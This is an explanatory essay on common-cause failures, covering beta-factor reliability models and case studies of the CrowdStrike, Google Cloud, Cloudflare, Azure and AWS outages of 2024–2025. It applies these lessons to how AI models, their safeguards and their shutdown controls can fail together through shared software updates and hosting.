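# Shared software updates and hosting as a common cause of failure in AI models, safeguards and shutdown controls

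## Why redundant systems fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several components fail at about the same time. Nuclear engineers developed much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s for pumps, valves and diesel generators, and the offshore oil industry later adopted it. It also applies to software, because thousands of organisations may run the same program, receive its updates from the same vendor and rent computers from the same cloud provider. Systems that look separate can therefore stop within minutes of one another. AI services also depend on shared software and hosting. A company that offers an AI model to the public runs it in data centres and surrounds it with safeguards, measures meant to prevent harm, such as a classifier that screens requests. It also needs a shutdown mechanism, meaning the people, credentials, commands and machinery that can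 stop the system. The protection these layers give depends partly on how many of them a single event can disable.

The usual way to get a reliable function out of unreliable parts is redundancy, which means having more than one part able to do the job. Suppose a safeguard fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed. Two such safeguards, either of which is enough alone, would seem to fail together only 1 time in 10,000, and three only 1 time in a million.

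The probability that A and B both fail is always P(A) × P(B given A), where the second term is the chance that B fails once A has failed. We can replace that term with P(B), and multiply 0.01 by 0.01, only if A's failure doesn't change the chance that B fails. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) starts from the same point. Without dependent failures, the chance of losing a function is essentially the product of the chances of losing each redundant set of equipment, and dependent failures raise the true figure above that product.

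Shared causes can matter even when they are infrequent. The Commission's guide includes a count of 2,654 equipment events at American reactors between 1972 and 1981, of which 113, a little over 4 per cent, were common-cause events. The share was higher for the breakers that shut a reactor down (11 of 72) than for one class of emergency feedwater pump (5 of 255). The guide still describes dependent events as major contributors to reactor incidents and accidents, partly because redundancy has been successful. Once redundancy has made coincidences between unrelated faults very rare, shared causes account for most of the simultaneous failures that remain.

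### Shared causes, cascades and single points of failure

A common-cause failure requires a root cause, which makes a component fail, and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. If humidity makes two moisture-sensitive devices in the same room fail, humidity is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling mechanism. A design decision can also couple components. At one American plant, a redundant safety system failed to start because the valves in both halves had motors too small to open them.

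The Commission sorts couplings into functional, spatial and human ones, and all three occur in computing. Two services that call the same login system are functionally coupled, and two servers in one building are spatially coupled. If one team installs the same change on both servers, they also have a human coupling, which remains even if the servers are on different continents.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Suppose two servers each carry 60 per cent of the load one server can bear. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 per cent and fails too. Common-cause failures, by contrast, must be failures that "are not consequences of each other", according to the definition in the international technical report ISO/TR 12489, quoted in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015). Spare capacity would have kept the second server running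 in the cascade, but no amount of it helps if both servers have just installed the same defective program. Real outages can involve both kinds of failure, as when a shared fault disables half the machines and the extra load then overwhelms the rest.

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Hauge and colleagues found an example in maintenance records from Norwegian oil and gas installations. Several emergency valves had closed too slowly at once, and investigators traced the problem to the one hydraulic unit that powered them all, although it had first looked like a common-cause failure of the valves. Nuclear analysts similarly distinguish a failed component, which needs repair or replacement, from a "functionally unavailable" one, which would work if it received power or instructions. The distinction matters for recovery because restoring a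 shared input can bring back everything that depends on it, but broken components must each be repaired, even if they broke for the same reason.

### The beta factor

The simplest measure of shared causes is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Before the beta factor came into use, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a federal assessment of accident risk at American nuclear plants, used what the Commission's guide lists as a "square root method", and only in selected cases. A 1976 study of a gas-cooled reactor design applied the beta factor to all its redundant active components. Practice stayed uneven for years, and a 1984 assessment of the Oconee plant in South Carolina left common causes out of its calculations.

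The second volume of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, which appeared in 1989, describes the beta factor as the first model that applied risk analysis used for common causes, and sets out the arithmetic. If p is the total probability that one component fails, a part βp comes from causes that hit the whole group, and the remainder, (1 − β)p, belongs to that component alone. For two components:

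P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If beta is 0.1, one failure in ten has a shared cause. For the two safeguards described earlier, which each fail on 1 demand in 100, the probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that both fail independently is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, roughly 11 times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent. Once the first safeguard has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is about 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

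A third safeguard barely helps. It shrinks the independent part of the failure probability from 0.009² to 0.009³, but the shared part stays at 0.001. The total falls by about 7 per cent, from 0.00108 to 0.0010007. If the safeguards failed independently, it would fall a hundredfold. The table gives the expected number of joint failures in a million demands for several values of beta.

| Safeguards, each failing on 1 demand in 100 | Independent | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
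|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 590 | 1,081 | 2,064 |
| Three | 1 | 501 | 1,001 | 2,001 |

The range of betas in the table is realistic for industrial equipment. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and proposed values between 11 and 20 per cent for valves, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's 2013 handbook. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic. However, some installations had no common-cause events for certain kinds of equipment, while others had a great many.

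Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 1 in 10, and nine of the techniques add no protection. For partial correlation, the beta-factor formula with a beta of only 0.1 gives a probability of about 1 in 100, which is 10 times lower than with perfect correlation but 100 million times higher than with independence. Dung and Mai study methods for training and understanding models, and they tentatively find that the seven methods they compare share many failure conditions. Shared software updates and hosting are a separate source of correlation, and they can make safeguards fail together even when their methods have nothing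 in common.

### What the number leaves out

A beta factor is estimated from past failures, and joint failures are rare. At the rates in the worked example, a pair of safeguards would need about 10,000 demands to produce ten joint failures, and a system that is redesigned every few months will never stay the same for that many demands. Even for reactors, the Commission found that no single plant had enough data for reliable estimates, so analysts had to pool data from the whole industry and judge whether each event applied to the plant they were studying.

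Estimating beta from failure records requires assumptions about how the plants tested their components. Suppose the records show 18 failures of one component alone and one failure of both. If the plants tested both components together each time, the estimate of beta is 2/(18 + 2), or 10 per cent. If they checked the second component only after the first had failed, it is 1/(18 + 1), or about 5 per cent. The records seldom show which kind of testing the plants used.

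The simple form also assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, but in reactors some shared causes have disabled only two pumps out of four. The Commission judged the model reasonably accurate, though slightly cautious, for up to three or four redundant components, and too pessimistic for more. Later models add parameters. The multiple Greek letter model adds gamma, the chance that a failure shared by two components extends to at least one more. With three safeguards, a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5, all three fail together about once in 2,000 demands, compared with once in 1,000 under the simple form. The bottom row of the table is therefore flat partly because it uses the simple form. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted. That model uses the proportion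 of failure events that involve one, two, three or more components.

The beta factor is even less suited to software. The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has an annex for estimating beta. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the method in the 2010 edition. An engineer answers 37 questions, such as whether the signal cables run separately and whether different people maintain each channel at different times, and adds up the scores. The paper objects that the standard does not explain where the scores come from. A draft of the annex, IEC (1997), states that its drafters had no data to calibrate the method and relied on engineering judgement. They also restricted it to hardware. The beta factor ties shared failures to the rate of random hardware faults,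 and that rate does not measure mistakes in a program. The 2010 edition keeps this restriction, according to the summary on the *IEC 61508-6:2010* page of the European Commission's Interoperable Europe site.

Timing is the other reason to be careful about applying the number to software. The annex gives the example of a cooling fan that serves several electronic channels. When the fan stops, the channels warm at different rates, and the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. A system that checks itself often enough can notice the first failure and shut down safely before the second, so the method allows a smaller beta for faults that automatic checks detect. With software, there is no such interval if every copy receives the same input at the same moment. Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, written at Lawrence Livermore National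 Laboratory about digital controls for reactors, notes that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread over time, whereas identical software in identical redundant systems can fail simultaneously. For a defect that makes every copy fail at once, the sensible beta is close to 1. The 0.1 in the worked example illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any AI service.

### The parts of a modern computing service

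Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, group their machines into geographic regions, each containing several separately powered sites called availability zones. Keeping copies of a service in two zones removes much of the spatial coupling, so a power cut or fire at one site leaves the other running. The functional and human couplings remain, because both zones may run the same management software and the same engineers may change it in both.

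Providers also divide each service into a control plane, which creates, changes and configures resources, and a data plane, which does the everyday work. For example, the control plane starts a new server, which then runs and answers requests as part of the data plane. If the control plane fails, running servers can often carry on, and customers may notice little until they need to change something.

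Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed component to a working one. If it has to start new servers or redirect traffic, it may need the control plane, so a fault that damages both the servers and the control plane can also prevent failover. Standby equipment can also break without anyone noticing. In the Commission's treatment, a standby component that fails at a constant rate λ and is tested every T months is out of order on a fraction λT/2 of the occasions when it is needed. A backup that breaks on average once in 100 months will be out of order about 0.5 per cent of the time with monthly tests and about 6 per cent with yearly ones. A failover path that is never exercised is likely to contain latent faults, which are defects that have no effect until particular conditions arise.

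A staged rollout guards against faulty software changes by sending each change to a small share of machines first and widening only if nothing breaks. The nuclear guide contains the same reasoning about pumps. If mechanics service three pumps a month apart, and test each pump a month after its service, a mistake made on the first will probably be found before anyone repeats it on the third. The method works as long as the mistake becomes apparent within the interval. A latent fault triggered by a certain date or an unusual input can pass every stage and reach all the machines before it has any effect.

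The last piece, the serving stack, is specific to AI. A trained model is a very large collection of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it onto suitable chips and sends it requests. The serving stack consists of the hardware and its drivers, the inference software that carries out the model's calculations, the routers that pick a machine for each request, and the gateways through which requests enter. An operator may run hundreds of copies of a model, so one burnt-out chip has almost no effect. But if every copy uses the same inference software, a defect there can reach them all, and if every request enters through one gateway, no copy can receive requests when that gateway stops.

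## Faulty updates sent to every machine at once

A software vendor can put the same defect on millions of computers with a single update. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by sending out a faulty file, which it withdrew after 78 minutes. The company later published a detailed technical account of the failure.

### How the file crashed Windows

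CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike issues new versions of the program as sensor releases. Between releases, it sends out small data files, called channel files, containing patterns that the sensor should look for. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads these files and compares the patterns with activity on the computer. This lets CrowdStrike respond to a new attack technique without changing any code.

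CrowdStrike introduced the fault in sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. That version added a new type of detection rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20.

The mismatch caused no failures for 142 days, until a rule checked the value of the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so a rule with a wildcard in that field never made the interpreter fetch the missing value. CrowdStrike's engineers chose their test data by hand and put a wildcard there every time. The 12 automated test cases passed, as did a stress test on 5 March. Four rules that the company sent to customers between 5 March and 24 April also worked.

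On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the rules against the definition, which listed 21 fields, so the new rule passed. Nobody ran it through the interpreter that would process it on customers' machines.

The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the interpreter looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list, a mistake called an out-of-bounds read, and treated the number it found there as an address. The number passed the code's check for a zero address, but it pointed to memory that the machine could not read.

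The interpreter runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Windows stops the whole machine when kernel code makes an invalid read of this kind. The same mistake in an ordinary application would have crashed only that application. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed the out-of-bounds read from crash reports that customers had shared. It also explained why security companies accept the risk of working in the kernel. Kernel software can monitor the whole system, can load before most malicious programs, and is hard to switch off even for an attacker with administrator rights, but it can't fail and restart as an ordinary application can.

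CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It reached Windows machines that were online in that interval and ran version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's sensor. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but gives no method for the estimate. Microsoft could not have calculated the figure from crash reports alone, because it collects only a sample of them, and only from customers who agree to send them.

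The disruption was much larger than 1 per cent would suggest, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, many of which run critical services. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) listed airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the disrupted sectors, and TechTarget added government agencies. The cost is much less certain. Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024) reported billions of dollars in losses to Fortune 500 and other companies, but did not say who made that estimate.

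### Why the file skipped the staged rollout

CrowdStrike already released sensor code in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how each release went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to run the latest version or either of the two before it.

Channel files went through none of these steps. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code or a kernel driver, and wanted them to reach customers as fast as attackers change their methods. It also trusted the validator, and the four earlier rules had caused no trouble. So a cautious customer that kept its computers two versions behind received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else, and its machines crashed too if that older version was 7.11 or later.

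Treating the update as data rather than code offered little protection, because the data determined which part of the code would run. The 21st field made the interpreter run code that no test had exercised. Certification left the same gap. CrowdStrike puts each sensor release through Microsoft's hardware certification programme with that day's channel files, so later files run inside the certified program without having been part of the certification tests. The Stack similarly criticised CrowdStrike for relying on a validator instead of testing how its updates behaved on real machines.

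A staged rollout would very probably have caught this defect, since machines crashed at the next named-pipe event. Had CrowdStrike sent the file to only 1 per cent of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The argument against staging is that slower delivery leaves customers exposed to new attacks for longer. CrowdStrike's two reports don't estimate how many attacks would succeed in the extra hours, so they can't be used to compare the harm from the two approaches. The company introduced staged rollouts for channel files within weeks, which suggests that it found the delay acceptable.

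### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

The sensor saves its channel files to the computer's disk, and CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup. A crashed machine therefore restarted, loaded the driver, read the same file and crashed again. By 05:27 CrowdStrike had a good version on its servers, but machines that couldn't stay running couldn't download it, so each one had to be repaired separately.

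GeekWire reported that the repair was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only a minimum of software, and delete the faulty file. At first people had to do this by hand. Disk encryption can slow the repair, because a technician may need a recovery key to reach the files. TechTarget reported on a workaround for BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, that might help CrowdStrike's customers. An organisation that keeps its recovery keys on a Windows server with the same sensor would have to repair that server first, unless it had another copy of the keys.

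CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repair techniques to 22 July, three days after the crash. Compared with the week before the update, more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so it was nearly back to normal after ten days. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the proportion of crashed machines back in service on 24 July must have been lower.

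Recovery also took a lot of labour. Microsoft (2024) had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and released a recovery tool, although the defective software wasn't its own.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply 21 inputs and added a check that stops the interpreter reading past the end of its list. Its build tools now compare the number of inputs in each rule type with the number the code provides. Automated tests put a specific pattern into every field, and engineers now run on every new rule the tests they previously ran only on the first rule of each type. New rules go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait between groups, and customers can decide when and where channel files arrive. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

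The sensor's position in the kernel changed much less. Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 to discuss safer deployment and share its own practices (Microsoft, 2024). CIO Dive reported that the participants also discussed how security products could do more of their work outside the kernel, including protection against tampering. CrowdStrike had committed to using Windows features that allow this as they were introduced, but warned that significant work remained before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver. In October 2024 it knew of no plan by Microsoft to withdraw its kernel access. With that access in place, another defect in kernel code could still crash a machine, and staged rollout is the main protection for the rest of the fleet.

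### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

In the second half of 2025 or just before it, configuration data triggered outages at three large cloud companies. None of the companies had meant to change how its service behaved for customers.

The component that failed at Google Cloud was Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's programming interfaces is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google runs a separate copy in each region, which should keep a failure in one region from affecting others. On 29 May 2025, according to Cyber Security News, engineers deployed code for additional quota checks. They rolled it out region by region, but the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the code did not run.

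That policy change, made on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, contained blank fields by mistake. Google manages quotas globally, so its database copied the policy to every region within seconds, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). Service Control then read the policy in each region, tried to use a missing value, and crashed repeatedly. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, gave the same explanation of the dormant code and the blank fields.

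Google also stated in its report that a feature flag would have let it catch the problem before customers saw it, according to the copy that Ventrata, a Google customer, posted on its status page. A feature flag is a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually, starting with internal projects.

The outage lasted up to seven hours for some services. According to BTW Media, existing computing resources and data streams (the data plane) largely kept working, but the interfaces that customers use to inspect, change or recover them (the control plane) often failed.

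### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. A program called the core proxy handles each request. One of its modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that a request came from an automated program, or bot, and customers can write rules that block requests with a bad score. The model needs a "feature file" that lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network, because the people who run malicious bots change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

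At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers changed the access permissions on the database from which the file is built. The query that builds the file did not specify which part of the database to search. After the change it found the same traits in more than one place and listed them repeatedly. The proxy had a fixed limit of 200 features, far above the 60 or so in normal use, and the new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare described the file as doubling in size, but twice 60 is 120, so the number of rows must have grown by more than that.)

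The two versions of the proxy in service at the time responded differently:

- The newer version crashed when it hit the limit, and visitors to the websites behind it received error pages.
- The older version returned no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Cloudflare treats a low score as the sign of a bot, so customers who blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real people. Customers who didn't use the score saw no effect.

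It took Cloudflare about three hours to restore most traffic, partly because the symptoms were misleading. Engineers were applying the permissions change to the database gradually, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network would recover for a few minutes and then fail again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence, and some engineers took this as further evidence of an attacker.

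The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and a correct file had restored most services by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019.

The outage also locked many customers out of the dashboard where they manage their settings. The login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had stopped working. Customers who had already logged in could still use the dashboard, but others could not log in between 11:30 and 13:10. A second lockout lasted from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. So a customer whose bot rule was blocking real visitors might have been unable to log in to change it.

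The outage also disrupted Access, the service that controls logins to companies' internal applications. People with open sessions kept them, but most new logins failed. None of the failed logins let anyone into an application, so in this respect the service failed closed, meaning that it refused requests it could not check. At 13:05 Cloudflare reduced the damage by moving Access and a storage service it needs onto an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but with milder effects.

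Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from customers, add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network, and review how each module of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong. These were still plans at the time, and ThousandEyes noted that the company had another outage on 5 December.

### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

The outage at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, shows most clearly that staged rollout is not a complete solution, because Microsoft used one and the faulty data still passed through it. Azure Front Door receives internet traffic at more than 200 sites around the world and directs it to customers' applications and many of Microsoft's own. In *Azure Front Door*, three Microsoft managers, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), explained how the safeguards worked and why they failed.

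Microsoft releases new versions of Front Door's code in stages over two to three weeks. Customers' settings, such as routing rules, also go out in stages, but Microsoft aimed to finish in 5 to 10 minutes because customers expect changes to take effect quickly. After each stage, a protection system checked error rates and response times before sending the settings further. Once the settings had reached every site, the system saved them as the "last known good" copy for automatic rollbacks.

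Earlier that month, on 9 October, the protection had blocked some faulty data, but engineers bypassed it while cleaning up by hand. The data spread and crashed servers at some sites, mostly in Europe and Africa.

On 29 October a different sequence of changes, involving two versions of the control plane, produced faulty data that passed every check. The servers loaded it and reported success, but crashed later, when clearing the old settings from memory triggered a latent fault in the clean-up code. By then the data had reached every site and overwritten the "last known good" copy, so the backup was faulty too.

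On each server the crash brought down the master process, which controls all the others. Restarting it required reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's summary of Microsoft's review, dates the outage from 15:41 UTC to 00:05 the next day. InfoQ (2025) reported that it disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, the Azure Portal and thousands of customers' websites. Microsoft moved the portal, where customers manage their Azure services, off Front Door at 17:26. It blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began the rollback at 17:40. Customers could not make changes freely again until 5 November.

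A saved copy does help when the settings themselves are sound but cannot be delivered. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 30 September 2026 in which some Azure gateways could not fetch their settings and recovered by using the last good copies stored on the machines.

To address the timing problem, Microsoft changed Front Door so that a server must finish processing new settings before it reports success. A crash now shows up within about 10 seconds, at the stage where it occurs. Microsoft also lengthened the waits between stages, and in December 2025 a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. Servers can keep carrying traffic on their old settings if the master process dies. Critical Microsoft services now have a separate group of servers that runs on day-old configuration, so a fault that takes effect within a day should not reach both groups.

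Microsoft also designed a component it calls the Food Taster, a separate process on each server that loads every new configuration first and carries no customer traffic. If a configuration crashes the Food Taster, the processes that serve customers never load it. Servers in the staged rollout had also loaded the real settings, but in processes they needed to keep running, so a crash there stopped customer traffic.

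### What the outages have in common

In all four cases the spare machines ran the same software and received the same data as the rest, so they failed too.

| Outage | Faulty data | How fast it spread | What the checks covered | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rule that used a 21st field | No stages; withdrawn after 78 minutes | The rule, against a definition with 21 fields | Sensor code that supplied 20 |
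| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota policy with blank fields | Seconds | New code, without the policy that would run it | The same code once the policy arrived |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Settings built by two control-plane versions | Stages with a target of 5–10 minutes in total | Server health while the settings loaded | Clean-up after loading |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Feature file with more than 200 entries | A new file every five minutes | The size limit, inside the live proxy | The proxy's handling of an oversized file |

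In the CrowdStrike and Google cases, engineers released the faulty code in stages and monitored it carefully, but it received no data during that period that would trigger the fault. The triggering data later went everywhere at once. Cloudflare's case was similar. Engineers changed the database permissions gradually, but each file generated from the database went to the whole network.

The checks tested something other than what ran, most clearly at CrowdStrike, where the validator and the sensor assumed different numbers of input fields. This description fits Cloudflare less well, because its limit of 200 features did detect the bad file, though only when the proxy loaded it. The damage came from how the proxy responded. If it had rejected the new file and kept using the previous one, the duplicate rows would probably have caused no outage.

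Operators have reasons to send updates quickly, some stronger than others. Google needs quotas to be consistent around the world, and customers of Microsoft's Front Door want their own changes to take effect quickly. Security data is urgent because attackers move fast, but it doesn't always have to be delivered instantly. For example, Microsoft updates Front Door's shared lists of attack signatures and suspicious addresses daily, in several stages, with more than 12 hours of observation. Whether the same delay would suit CrowdStrike or Cloudflare depends on how much damage attackers can do in half a day, which neither company measures in its accounts of the outages.

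Two of the four components that failed, CrowdStrike's sensor and Cloudflare's Bot Management, were there to protect other systems. Protective software is exposed to this kind of failure for several reasons. It has to run where it can see everything, such as in the kernel or in the path of every web request, so a crash can stop whatever it protects. Its makers also update it more often than most software, and customers who want full coverage install it on every machine. An organisation that puts the same security product on its main and backup servers has added a functional coupling between them, often because it was trying to be careful.

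Bot Management resembles the classifiers that screen requests to AI models, and its two failures would call for different kinds of monitoring. When the newer proxy crashed, Cloudflare's automated tests detected trouble at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors. The older proxy kept returning ordinary-looking responses but with meaningless scores of zero, so rules that block bots also blocked genuine visitors. If the same fault had set every score to its maximum, those rules would have let all bots through, and error counts would have looked normal.

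## Cloud regions and gateways that many services depend on

A shared service can fail even when nobody has sent it a faulty file that day. On 19 and 20 October 2025, two programs that maintain an address list interfered with each other, and much of the Northern Virginia cloud region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) malfunctioned for more than 14 hours. On 12 November 2026, a routine shift of traffic inside Microsoft 365 helped trigger a defect that engineers had introduced months earlier, and many users lost their email for almost a day. In both cases, automatic recovery systems added to the damage.

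### An empty address record at AWS

AWS rents out servers, storage and databases, and it calls its Northern Virginia region us-east-1. Customers keep data in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and other AWS services use it to store records they need to run. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back network addresses. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds capacity and removes broken machines, so AWS uses software to keep the directory up to date.

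AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes that software. A component called the DNS Planner regularly produces a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic for each endpoint (a name that customers connect to). A second component, the DNS Enactor, writes the plan into the directory. AWS runs three Enactors in three different availability zones so that losing one zone does not stop the updates.

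The failure required an unlucky order of events:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and began working through the endpoints. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
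4. Meanwhile the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address vanished from the endpoint's record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from applying any later plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

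This was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. A second check at the moment of writing would very probably have prevented it. The race also depended on redundancy, because a single Enactor could not have overwritten another Enactor's changes. AWS had removed the spatial coupling between the three Enactors by putting them in separate zones, but they all wrote to the same record, which was a single point of failure for everything that connected through it.

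From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, neither customers nor AWS's own services could open new connections to DynamoDB through the main endpoint. Engineers traced the failure to the DNS record after 50 minutes. At 1:15 a.m. temporary fixes got some internal services and repair tools working again, and at 2:25 a.m. engineers restored the record. Computers keep copies of DNS records for a while, so the last customers regained access at 2:40.

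AWS divides the whole event into three periods:

| What failed in us-east-1 | Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Launches of new servers | 2:25 a.m. to 10:36 a.m., with network faults on some new servers until 1:50 p.m. | 11 h 25 min in all |
| Some network load balancers, which spread requests over servers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |

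Server launches had been failing since 11:48 p.m. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, as usually happens when a control plane fails but the data plane does not. Yet most of the disruption came after engineers had repaired the database.

### Why servers still would not launch

EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, has a management system that holds a "lease" on each physical machine. The system must check in with every machine every few minutes to keep the lease, and it can't start a customer's server on a machine without one. These checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the database outage, and by 2:25 a.m. the system had to renew a very large number at once.

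It could not do so because each attempt had a time limit and there were too many to finish within it. Expired attempts went back into the queue as new work. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system can process 1,000 leases a minute, each attempt expires after 5 minutes, and 20,000 machines need a lease. In the first 5 minutes, the system renews 5,000 leases. The other 15,000 attempts expire in the queue, and 15,000 new attempts join behind them. If the system does not discard expired attempts, it spends the next 15 minutes processing them, and the new attempts expire in the meantime. It stays fully busy but renews no more leases. If engineers empty the queue and then admit 5,000 machines at a time, all 20,000 get a lease within 20 minutes.

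AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After several failed attempts, they took a similar approach at 4:14 a.m. and began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system. The restarts cleared the queues, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease.

The next system, Network Manager, then had its own backlog. It sends new servers the network settings they need to communicate, and hours of settings were delayed. From 6:21 to 10:36 a.m., new servers started normally but had no working connection.

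Those half-ready servers also disrupted the load balancers, which regularly test the machines behind them and stop using any that fail. The testing system was putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed their tests, passed the next ones and failed again. This switching overloaded the testing system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole zones out of use for some load balancers, leaving some applications with too little capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into use and stopped the connection errors.

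Other repair mechanisms also made the outage worse. Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, replaces a machine when its credentials expire without renewal. During the outage it tried to replace machines that only needed new credentials, and because no new servers would start, affected customers could not query their data. AWS finished restoring their access at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 24 hours after the database recovered. The replacement rule is sensible when one machine is broken and new ones are plentiful, but neither was true during the outage.

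AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a zone failover, test how the lease system recovers, and restrict incoming work more tightly as queues grow.

### Effects outside the region

Cloud providers present regions as separate, and the separation partly worked. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still read and write those copies, although changes took longer to replicate to and from Northern Virginia. Other customers were affected even though they had no servers in Northern Virginia.

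AWS's summary does not list which of its worldwide functions run in us-east-1, but the failures it reports show that several depended on the region:

- **Sign-in.** Until 1:25 a.m. many customers could not log in to the AWS console, the website where they manage their services. In other regions the errors hit people using an account's root credential, its master login, and companies whose own login systems went through AWS's general sign-in address.
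- **Data queries.** For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with credentials from AWS's identity service. A defect made Redshift look up users' groups through an interface in Northern Virginia, wherever the customer was. Customers who had set up local users inside Redshift noticed nothing.
- **Support.** Until 2:40 a.m. customers could not open, read or update support cases through the console.

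The support system had failed over to another region, as designed. It then queried a separate system that holds customers' account details. The support system was designed to skip that system if it didn't respond, but it responded with invalid data, and the support system turned legitimate customers away. Cloudflare's older proxy caused similar trouble a month later by giving every visitor a bot score of zero. In both cases the software could have worked around a missing response, or at least reported an error, but it treated incorrect data as valid.

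Many other services inside the region also depended on DynamoDB or on new servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on failures in data-centre networks, reports that 141 AWS services were affected. A customer that avoided DynamoDB in its own software could still depend on it through one of these services.

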